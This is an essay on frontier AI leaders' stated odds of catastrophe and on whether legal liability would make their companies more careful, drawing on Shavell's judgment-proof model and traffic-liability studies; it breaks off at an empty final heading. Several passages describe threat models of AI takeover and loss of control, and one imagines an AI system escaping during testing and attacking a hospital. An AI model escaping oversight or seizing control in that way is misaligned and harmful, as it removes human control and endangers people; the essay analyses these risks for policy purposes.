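# AI leaders' stated odds of catastrophe and whether liability would slow them

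## What AI company leaders have said about catastrophe, and why it bears on liability

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Since 2023, people who run or help govern these companies have said publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably severe disaster, and some have estimated the probability. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom). The term started on internet forums around 2009 and reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

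Legal liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to take precautions, because these usually cost less than a court judgment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly." Musk has put his own figure as high as 20 percent. Axios reported both numbers in *Amodei on AI*. Both men's companies have kept training more capable models, though a catastrophe on the scale they describe would presumably reach them and their families too. Liability may not stop them either, since a person who accepts a risk of death may also accept a risk of lawsuits. But the threat of damages might slow them even though the shared danger has not, because a company pays its own damages, while a catastrophe also harms its rivals.

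### What leaders said before September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the earliest joint statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, as Royle (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed. Signing committed them to the view that the risk deserved attention, but the statement gave no odds, and a signer could have thought the risk very small.

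Amodei went further than most when Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked him for his p(doom) at the company's September 2025 summit in Washington. He said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well." Those figures leave no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably giving a rough sense of proportion rather than a careful estimate. In 2023 he had given a range of 10 to 25 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column "What if they're right?", Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), and much of the other coverage repeat that range without naming the occasion.

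Shontell puts Musk's estimate of the odds of catastrophe between 10 and 20 percent, while Axios gives only the 20 percent figure. A remark he made in July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, may be more revealing. He thought AI would most likely turn out well, but he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." He seems willing to keep building AI despite the risk, but one offhand line is thin evidence of how he would weigh a court judgment against his company.

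The other chief executives have declined to give a figure. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that he was optimistic about doom scenarios even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high." As Axios summarized his reasoning, the higher the risk climbs, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the worst. His optimism therefore rests on people responding to the risk. New liability rules could be part of that response, so it is awkward to cite his optimism as a reason not to adopt them.

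In a February 2024 podcast interview, Hassabis would say only that the probability was above zero and "worth researching really carefully." Ibrahim, his chief AI readiness officer, told Royle in August 2026, "It's not zero," and "Anything beyond that is just me guessing."

Altman has been the least specific. In October 2025 he described the risk as "big enough to take seriously." On July 30, 2026, a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he answered "very low," refused to give a range, and added that anyone who could name an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future. The bad outcomes he describes do not always include extinction. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he named two on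 Raj Shamani's podcast: people cede control to AI systems and cannot recover it, or one person, company or country becomes far too powerful.

Some prominent figures reject the worry. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, considers any estimate a wild guess but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust," according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). In April 2024 he put the odds below 0.01 percent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put them at zero. Their conduct is consistent with their views, because they see no catastrophe to be deterred from. They would presumably treat liability as any manufacturer does, as a cost of ordinary accidents.

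Among the current heads of these four developers, only two have given the estimates behind the common claim that AI leaders put the odds at 10 to 25 percent. Altman, Pichai and Hassabis have all acknowledged the danger but have not publicly given estimates.

### September 2026 and after

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives," as quoted by NDTV Profit. In a longer extract in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he claims that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press voice the same fear in private. Coxon gave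 no percentage in that passage. His account of private conversations is secondhand, and he had just quit in protest, but he had been in a position to hear them.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, under human control. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that some readers took his post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares.

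Four days after Coxon's post, Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei whether he shared Coxon's assessment and what probability he would assign. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him," IBTimes Australia reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He pointed out that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player in the industry. The phrase "neither company" in Coxon's post shows that this praise offered little reassurance.

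In Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, Amodei backed away from giving a single probability of catastrophe. He said his earlier figures were "unconditional probabilities," an easy way to express himself, but that talk of a 10 percent chance makes the matter sound like "a roll of the dice." He now preferred to say that the risk depends on which path the industry takes. If it takes the right paths, "the chance of something going wrong is very low," but on the wrong path the chance could be higher than the single figure suggests. He said going too slowly is also dangerous, because then "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology." He had published an essay that same weekend asking the industry to slow down.

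The two ways of talking are connected by simple arithmetic. An unconditional probability is an average over the paths, weighted by how likely each one is. Write C for catastrophe, R for the right path and W for the wrong one:

P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(W) × P(C | W)

P(C | R) is the probability of catastrophe given that the world takes the right path. Amodei gave no values, so suppose it is 2 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one. A person who thinks the world has a 60 percent chance of taking the wrong path would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.40, or about 25 percent. A person who thinks the wrong path has only a 30 percent chance would put it at about 13 percent. Their estimates differ because they disagree about what people will do, even though they agree on how dangerous AI is on either path.

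The fork is the better framing for a question about law, because a law can only affect the choice of path. If the outcome were already down to chance, there would be nothing left to deter. But the fork also commits Amodei to less than his 25 percent estimate does, because he put no number on either path or on the chance of ending up on the wrong one.

Altman spoke to Fortune the day before Amodei's CNN interview. Shontell paraphrases him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Read literally, that means he would accept no risk, yet six weeks earlier he had described the risk as "very low" rather than zero. Either he doesn't consider OpenAI's work a gamble, or his rule has exceptions he didn't mention. In November he gave a warning without odds. If the world and the AI companies treated the next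 four years as they had the last four, he said, "I think that would be very bad," according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

The fullest set of figures comes from Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee on September 9. He is not an executive, but he is one of the people formally responsible for overseeing a frontier developer, and he earlier helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. He said the numbers expressed subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

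By November, Christiano was putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI by the fastest and easiest route. He was speaking in the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage within a year at "maybe 20 percent", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) makes clear that the coin flip applies only to the fastest route. Christiano hopes the world will do better, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

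A week later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and at significantly more than 10 percent if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that humans could no more resist them than one person could hold back the US Army. *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that definition, along with his caveat that any figure is a subjective opinion.

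Anthropic then described the danger in a legal document, the papers it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight, but it gave no odds. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company plays the danger down by raising existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings, told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. Such routine disclosures are weaker evidence of what executives believe than something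 they say unprompted.

**Public statements on AI catastrophe, 2023 to November 2026**

| Speaker | Date | Setting | Odds or words | Event meant | Time horizon | Depends on what society does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 2023 | Repeated by Axios and Shontell | 10–25 percent | Catastrophe; wording varies by report | None | No |
| Amodei | Sept. 17, 2025 | Axios summit, Washington | 25 percent, "really, really badly" | Not defined | None | No |
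| Amodei | Sept. 12, 2026 | CNN interview | "very low" on the right paths | "Something going wrong" | None | Yes |
| Musk (xAI) | By July 2025 | Repeated by Axios | Up to 20 percent | AI destroys humanity | None | No |
| Pichai (Google) | June 2025 | Fridman podcast | "actually pretty high" | Doom scenarios | None | Yes, he expects people to rally |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Feb. 2024 | Podcast | Above zero | Doom, not defined | None | Not stated |
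| Ibrahim (Google DeepMind) | Aug. 2026 | Interview with Royle | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | None | Not stated |
| Altman (OpenAI) | July 30, 2026 | Capitol Hill, to TMZ | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None | Not stated |
| Altman | Nov. 2026 | Reported by Business Today | "very bad" | Not defined | Four years | Yes |
| LeCun (AMI Labs) | By Sept. 2026 | Reported by Scribner | Less likely than nuclear holocaust | Doom | None | Not stated |
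| Christiano (OpenAI board) | Sept. 9, 2026 | Personal statement | 4 percent; 15 percent | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | No, all things considered |
| Christiano | Nov. 2026 | Hinton Lectures | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | None | Yes, on the fastest route |
| Christiano | Nov. 2026 | Hinton Lectures | "maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | No |
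| Christiano | Nov. 16, 2026 | Patel podcast | Nearer 10 percent than 1 | AI takeover | One year | Higher if developers race |
| Coxon (formerly Anthropic) | Sept. 8, 2026 | Post on X | "could kill us all" | Human extinction | End of the decade | Not stated |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | Sept. 8, 2026 | Public post | Over 10 percent | Human extinction | Ten years | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Oct. 26, 2026 | Share-sale filing | "catastrophic or existential risks" | Not defined | None | Yes, on safeguards |

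### Why nobody can compare or score these numbers

The speakers are describing different events. Scribner notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying. Altman would consider it a disaster if one company held far too much power, even if nobody died.

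Reporters further blur which event the odds refer to. VandeHei asked Amodei about the destruction of humanity, and Amodei answered about things going badly. Scribner's article presents his 10 to 25 percent as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome," while the Axios column presents it as the chance that AI "wipes away our species." These are very different claims, and the more extreme one spreads more easily.

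The period each estimate covers matters as much. Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Christiano's 4 percent covers a single year, so it describes a more pressing danger despite being the smaller number, though the danger is losing control and not extinction as such. His two September figures also imply that he expects the yearly risk to rise, because a steady 4 percent a year would accumulate to 11.5 percent over three years, and he said 15. Amodei's 25 percent can't be converted to a yearly rate because it has no end date. It would be 5.6 percent a year if spread over five years, but 0.3 percent if spread over a century.

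The stated odds also depend on the conditions attached to them. Within a single week in November, Christiano's figures ranged from about 10 percent to about 50 percent, depending on which event he meant and whether he assumed that developers would hurry. Part of the rise since September is a real change of mind. According to Infobae, he told his Toronto audience that two months earlier he had given even odds to a sustained acceleration of AI progress, and that he now put the odds at around two thirds, based on data he considered weak. Even with one careful speaker, it is hard to tell how much of a change comes from new evidence and how much from a different question.

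It can also be unclear whether an estimate reflects only the speaker's own judgment or also other people's views. In June 2024 Hinton put the odds above 50 percent on his independent impression, and at 10 to 20 percent once he took account of what other people thought. Both answers are honest, but if a jury heard only one, its idea of what he believed would depend on which one it heard.

The estimates are also impossible to check against experience. A weather forecaster who says "10 percent chance of rain" on a thousand days can count how many of them were wet. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about whose estimate is better. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 4 percent chance in the coming year and another gives it 20 percent. If the year passes safely, the first had assigned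 that outcome a probability of 0.96 and the second 0.80, so the evidence favors the first by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. It would take about a dozen such years, with both forecasters giving the same estimates each year, to favor the first by 9 to 1.

Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess." Axios observed that inside a lab a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. I would not treat the labs' usage as an excuse, since a regulator that unsure whether a reactor might explode would hardly license it. But it does mean that we can learn almost nothing from the difference between one person's 10 percent and another's 25 percent, though we can learn a good deal from the gap between "above 10 percent" and LeCun's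 "below 0.01."

For liability, the quantity that matters most is the added risk from one company's decision, meaning the change in the probability of catastrophe that the decision causes. Even a perfectly defined p(doom) would not provide it, because p(doom) is a total that covers the danger from every developer in every country, along with governments and criminals who misuse the technology. The added risk from one decision may be far smaller. In the invented fork, the total is about 25 percent. If one company stopped work and thereby cut the chance of the wrong path from 60 to 58 percent, the total would fall by 0.02 × 0.38, or about three quarters of one percentage point. A leader could believe both figures without contradiction, though he could also be wrong about the second or find it convenient to believe.

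### What surveys of researchers add

Company leaders are few and have interests at stake, so surveys of researchers make a useful check. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with much higher answers pulled the average up to 14.4 percent, so the average alone makes the typical researcher sound more alarmed than he was. The survey is also dated, because its respondents answered before AI agents could work alone for hours and before the events that changed Christiano's views.

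A 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland has a nearer horizon and a much lower bar. Its 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. For the risk that AI's dangerous capabilities produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030 they gave 12 percent, and they gave another 12 percent for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column "AI titans' biggest private fear." Both figures assume efforts to reduce the risk. Without such efforts, both exceed 20 percent. (The two risks overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.)

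Catastrophe in this study means more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina passed the damage threshold in 2005. The 12 percent figure for catastrophe therefore cannot confirm or refute Hubinger's 10 percent for extinction.

The lower bar is an advantage when considering liability, though, because after a $100 billion disaster the courts are still open, victims can still hire lawyers and the company may still have money. Anthropic alone has about $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's reading of its filing. The gap between 12 percent and more than 20 percent is also a rough expert estimate of how much the risk depends on precautions, a dependence Amodei described without numbers. If liability works at all, it does so by moving developers from the higher figure toward the lower. The published averages don't show how much of that change depends on developers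 rather than governments or the public.

### The legal ideas

A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can make the wrongdoer pay. If a driver runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg, he owes her the hospital bill, but she has to bring the case herself and show that he caused the injury. Anthropic warned in its filing that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, CBS News reported.

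Economists value tort law as a remedy for *externalities*, which are harms to people outside a transaction. For example, a customer might buy access to a model and use it to help design a pathogen that sickens people who had no dealings with the customer or the developer. Without liability, neither party has a financial reason to take those illnesses into account. A damages award gives the developer a reason by making it pay for the harm.

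*Compensatory damages* aim to put the victim back where she would have been without the harm. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's billing records and the hospital spends $3 million rebuilding them, the compensatory award is $3 million. *Punitive damages* are added to punish or deter conduct that a court finds especially bad. If the developer had known that its agent deleted records and shipped it anyway, a jury might add another $6 million.

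Whether a company owes anything depends on the standard the court applies. Under *negligence*, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test, under which a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose a $10 million security upgrade would have cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The upgrade would have saved $50 million in expected harm, so skipping it was negligent. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why a leader's p(doom) cannot simply be used as P. The test depends on how much the omitted precaution would have reduced the risk.

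Under *strict liability*, care is no defense. A demolition firm whose blast cracks a neighbor's wall pays for the wall, however carefully it placed the charges. The choice between the two standards matters for a company that might take every reasonable precaution and still cause a disaster. That company would owe nothing under negligence, so the risk that remains despite its precautions would give it no financial reason to reconsider building the system. If it had to pay for the harm under strict liability, it would have a reason to build less, or later.

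*Expected liability* puts a number on the threat as the company sees it in advance:

expected liability = chance of causing harm × chance that a court then holds the company liable × sum that victims could collect

A developer with a 2 percent chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and a 50 percent chance of losing the resulting lawsuit, faces an expected liability of $200 million (0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion). It would pay up to that amount to make the accident impossible. For human extinction, the chance of losing a lawsuit is zero because no court would remain to hear the claim, so the expected liability is zero regardless of p(doom). Liability could therefore affect the risk of the worst outcomes only through claims over smaller harms, which leave someone to sue.

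Liability also deters a company too little when the harm it might cause falls well short of extinction but is still more than it could pay. Such a company is called *judgment-proof*. If the accident in the example caused $2 trillion in harm at the same odds, the expected liability would be $20 billion with full payment. If victims could collect only $131 billion, which is Anthropic's cash and a crude stand-in for what a company and its insurers could pay, the expected liability would fall to $1.3 billion, and the company would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims might collect more if insurance added to that sum, or less because other creditors would compete for the same money, and thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

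A *liability cap* creates the same shortfall by law. Lawmakers limit what a company has to pay for one event, usually to keep a risky industry in business, as the United States has done for nuclear power since 1957. With a cap of $10 billion, the developer in the example would face an expected liability of $100 million, and it would pay the same for a $10 billion accident as for a $2 trillion one.

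## The view that damages cannot deter people who already accept the risk of death

A shortage of money or a legal cap weakens the threat of damages without removing it. A more radical objection applies even to a company that could pay any judgment in full. If Amodei and Musk meant what they said about the odds, they have already accepted a danger to their own lives, and people who will risk death for a project seem unlikely to abandon it over a lawsuit. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

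1. The leader believes that his company's work could contribute to a catastrophe that would kill him.
2. He would rather lose any sum a court could take than lose his life.
3. He knows this and continues anyway.
4. A person who continues despite a large possible loss will not stop because someone adds a smaller one.
5. So the threat of damages will not change what he does.

A comparison with an ordinary polluter makes this view persuasive. A factory owner who lives upstream can dump waste into a river without drinking it, so the law has to give him a reason to care about the people downstream. The head of a frontier AI developer could also be killed by the catastrophe he risks causing. That gives him a stronger reason for caution than any court could, yet he has continued development.

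Extinction would also leave no court to award damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that damages could go unpaid after disasters that people survive, too. Some could disrupt society so badly that the legal system stops working. Even if the courts stayed open, compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil still supports liability, but he would aim much of it at smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes.

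Liability could fail to deter AI executives for two separate reasons. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, even a timid executive would have no damages to fear. An executive who already accepts the risk of death might also ignore the threat of damages while the courts still work.

### How limited assets weaken deterrence

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models how people behave when they could be liable for more than they can pay. In its simplest example, a person with $30,000 who could face $100,000 in liability treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000. By the same logic, a firm with $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion in harm takes care as if the harm were $100 billion.

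In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Write L for the harm and A for the firm's assets, where A is less than L. Society does best when the firm minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its average financial result minimizes this instead:

x + p(x) × A

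Some invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening if the firm spends nothing on safety, and each $1 billion of spending halves the risk that remains. (Shavell treats care as effort with a money value, so it doesn't reduce what victims can collect, and the example follows him.)

**A firm with $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion in harm**

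| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Spending plus expected harm | Spending plus expected payment by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 billion | 5% | $51 billion | $6 billion |
| $2 billion | 2.5% | $27 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $3 billion | 1.25% | $15.5 billion | **$4.25 billion** |
| $4 billion | 0.63% | $10.25 billion | $4.63 billion |
| $5 billion | 0.31% | $8.13 billion | $5.31 billion |
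| $6 billion | 0.16% | **$7.56 billion** | $6.16 billion |
| $7 billion | 0.08% | $7.78 billion | $7.08 billion |

Spending $6 billion to reduce the risk would be best for society, but the firm stops at $3 billion, which leaves the risk eight times as high as it would be at $6 billion. That is a serious failure of deterrence, but the threat of losing $100 billion still leads the firm to cut the risk from 10 percent to 1.25 percent.

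A firm also takes more care when it has more to lose. With $200 billion at stake, the same firm would spend a fourth billion dollars on safety and halve the remaining risk again. Only a firm with less than $20 billion would spend nothing, because its first billion would reduce its expected payments by less than a billion. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and above some threshold their care increases with their assets. His model therefore does not support the claim that damages cannot deter a rich company.

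The legal standard matters too, because a firm gains more from the last bit of safety spending under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the firm has $400 billion and courts regard $6 billion of safety spending as proper care. Under strict liability, it would stop at $5 billion. Under negligence, it would spend the sixth billion to escape liability, even though its assets cover less than half of the harm. A firm with only $100 billion would still underspend and risk the lawsuit. But this depends on judges knowing what proper care is. Anthropic told California lawmakers, in a letter that Weil quotes, that best practices in AI safety are still the subject of original research.

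For AI leaders, the bigger decision may be whether to build a system at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million. In the invented case, the firm with $100 billion counts $4.25 billion as the full cost of going ahead, so it would pursue a project worth $7 billion to it. The project's real cost is about $7.6 billion even with the best precautions, so the firm ought to drop it.

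Shavell suggests several remedies, including compulsory insurance, safety regulation and holding other people liable if they have assets and can control the firm. He also suggests criminal liability, since the fear of prison might make people take good care when the risk of losing their assets would not. Prison is a problem for the argument that damages cannot deter people who accept a risk of death. Most people would rather go to prison than die, so if accepting that risk made someone indifferent to every lesser penalty, an AI executive who accepted it would also ignore the threat of prison. He seems much less likely to ignore prison than a financial loss to his company.

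### Would Altman or Musk act differently with $80 billion set aside?

If the problem is that companies have too little to lose, one remedy is to require them to hold more assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may improve people's decisions about whether to do something dangerous and how carefully to do it, but may also exclude some people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part.

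Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that the threat of damages would do much to change how the leaders of frontier developers act. He asks readers whether they would expect Altman and Musk to act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident, then asks the same about $80 billion. His gut feeling is that they would not. The $20 billion is his estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Trout works for a startup that insures AI systems, though he says it did not fund the research.

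Trout concludes that a shortage of assets cannot be the main thing distorting these companies' decisions. The simple model includes only the money a company has now and leaves out future profits, the privileges the company would lose in bankruptcy, and everything its leaders want besides money. He gives more weight to competition for the market, to safety research that costs one company a lot and helps its rivals for free, and to founders' overconfidence.

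He still sees a role for liability and insurance. He wants a law that makes frontier developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own together. Such an insurer would charge for the risk in advance, so developers would have to budget now for a remote and uncertain loss. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund alone. His proposal suggests he thinks financial incentives can still influence the people in charge.

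Trout's thought experiment is also a weaker test than it seems, because a cash requirement changes only how much victims could collect, not what a company is liable for. Shavell's model also predicts that the requirement will change nothing for a company that already has more than the required sum. Anthropic, with its roughly $131 billion, could now meet even the higher figure without raising more money. So a reader can answer "no" to Trout's question and still think that damages deter.

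"No" is also not obviously the right answer for OpenAI as it stood when Trout was writing. By his figures, the company was projecting about $13 billion in revenue for 2025, so $80 billion in idle cash would have equaled roughly six years of revenue. The rule might have slowed OpenAI a good deal because it could not have spent that money on chips or staff, which has nothing to do with lawsuits. A better test of deterrence would hold the cash constant and ask whether Altman or Musk would act differently if Congress made their companies strictly liable for every catastrophe their systems caused, or abolished their liability altogether.

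### The argument that companies already have enough reason to be careful

Some people who take AI catastrophes seriously doubt the value of liability for a different reason. They argue that a disaster that cost $1 billion would already be terrible for Microsoft or Meta, which would lose customers and face angry regulators. The prospect of also paying damages, perhaps years later, would hardly change what the companies do. Requiring insurance might, but they consider that a roundabout way of requiring a license, and think a government that wants licenses should require them directly.

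This argument assumes that the prospect of disaster already deters an executive so much that damages would be redundant. The argument from accepted death reaches a similar conclusion by assuming the opposite, that the prospect of disaster doesn't deter him, so damages won't either. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain how both assumptions can be true of the same person.

The commercial argument is strongest for harm to customers. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win business from its competitors. Trout finds that economic theory broadly supports this: liability adds less when the victims are customers, because they can take their money elsewhere. But if an AI system escapes during testing and attacks a hospital that never bought anything from the developer, the hospital has no business to take elsewhere. Competition also gives companies less reason to invest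 in precautions against rare disasters, because those precautions do little to attract buyers.

A company that causes an accident doesn't bear all of the reputational damage, either. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators who had done nothing wrong. Trout expects a major AI accident to have the same effect. A careless developer's rivals would then bear much of the commercial loss, so the developer would have less reason to be careful than the size of the backlash suggests.

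The most useful reply is that lawsuits can uncover evidence. A court can make a company hand over its internal messages, test results and server records. Without a legal claim, outsiders might never learn why an AI system caused a disaster or whether the company had ignored warnings. Even if the damages don't deter a chief executive, regulators, investors and engineers at other companies can still learn from the documents.

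Lawsuits don't always get that far, though. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damning facts began to emerge about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. Trout recounts that other nuclear plant owners pressed the two sides to stop, and they abruptly settled out of court. Companies can end a lawsuit by settling, but AI companies would find it harder to avoid a rule that made them publish accident reports.

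### Drivers risk their lives and still respond to liability

The argument from accepted death is weak because someone who has accepted a large loss can still be deterred by a smaller additional one. People weigh what they stand to gain against everything they stand to lose. For example, a driver might value arriving ten minutes early at $4 and be willing to pay $3 to remove the danger that speeding poses to his own life, so he speeds. If speeding also exposes him to an average of $2 in liability to people he might hit, the total rises to $5, which exceeds the $4 benefit, and he slows down. The liability changes his decision even though it is smaller than the risk he had already accepted.

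An AI leader's decision to continue shows that he thinks the gain is worth the danger, but not how much liability it would take to change his mind. It may not even show that he has accepted much extra danger, if he thinks others would build the technology without him. Death and damages are also separate risks, because he would have to survive an accident to see his company pay for it. He might accept a small chance of dying and still hate the idea of spending the next decade in court.

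Driving offers a real test of this view, because careless drivers endanger themselves as well as others. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied the effects of reducing drivers' liability in American states in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. Sixteen states had adopted no-fault systems by 1975. In these systems, a driver's own insurer pays for his losses whoever caused the crash, and he can sue the other driver only if his injuries or costs pass a threshold. A reckless driver in such a state is as likely to die in a given crash as before, but he is less likely to be sued. If fear for their own lives already made drivers as careful as they would ever be, the change should not have affected the number of deaths.

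Cohen and Dehejia used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most states that limited lawsuits made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier studies had mixed up the effects of the two changes. To separate them, Cohen and Dehejia compared places that had no-fault limits with places that had only compulsory insurance, and left out states with hybrid systems. They also controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and unemployment.

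Cohen and Dehejia found that limits on liability raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, which they estimated to be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths in the United States, depending on the year. States with stricter limits on lawsuits also had more deaths. They kept the 6 percent estimate in the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2004.

Insurance is a second test, since it reduces what a driver pays after a crash but doesn't protect him from injury. Cohen and Dehejia found that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent. This counts against the possibility, which they considered, that concern for their own safety would keep insured drivers just as careful. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, similarly reports that death rates tended to be higher when states required drivers to carry more insurance.

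The 6 percent estimate for no-fault laws could easily be too high or too low. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though they had far fewer observations. Earlier researchers had disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased deaths, but four years later Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. On balance, though, this evidence is against the idea that people who risk their lives stop caring about legal costs.

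Careless driving, like careless AI development, can both kill the person responsible and expose him to a lawsuit, which is the similarity that matters most for the argument. The two are otherwise very different. Traffic accidents kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, so insurers know what a bad driver costs and can charge him for it, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. After almost every car crash, the courts still work and someone is able to sue, which may not be true after an AI catastrophe. Drivers also accept only a tiny risk of death on each trip, far below the 10 or 25 percent that some AI leaders have mentioned.

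The difference in numbers makes the comparison harder still. Among more than a hundred million drivers, some will always be close enough to slowing down that a modest legal cost will make them do it. Deaths could rise 6 percent even if most drivers changed nothing. Only a handful of people run frontier developers, and possibly none of them is close to the point where damages would change their decisions.

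Damages might still fail to deter AI leaders because of what they expect to gain. Trout thinks the leaders sincerely believe that whoever wins the race to build human-level AI will decide the fate of humanity. Someone who believes this might well ignore a $100 billion judgment. His reason would be what he expects to gain rather than his acceptance of the risk of death, so he would be just as hard to deter if AI posed no danger to his own life.

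## The view that liability still deters

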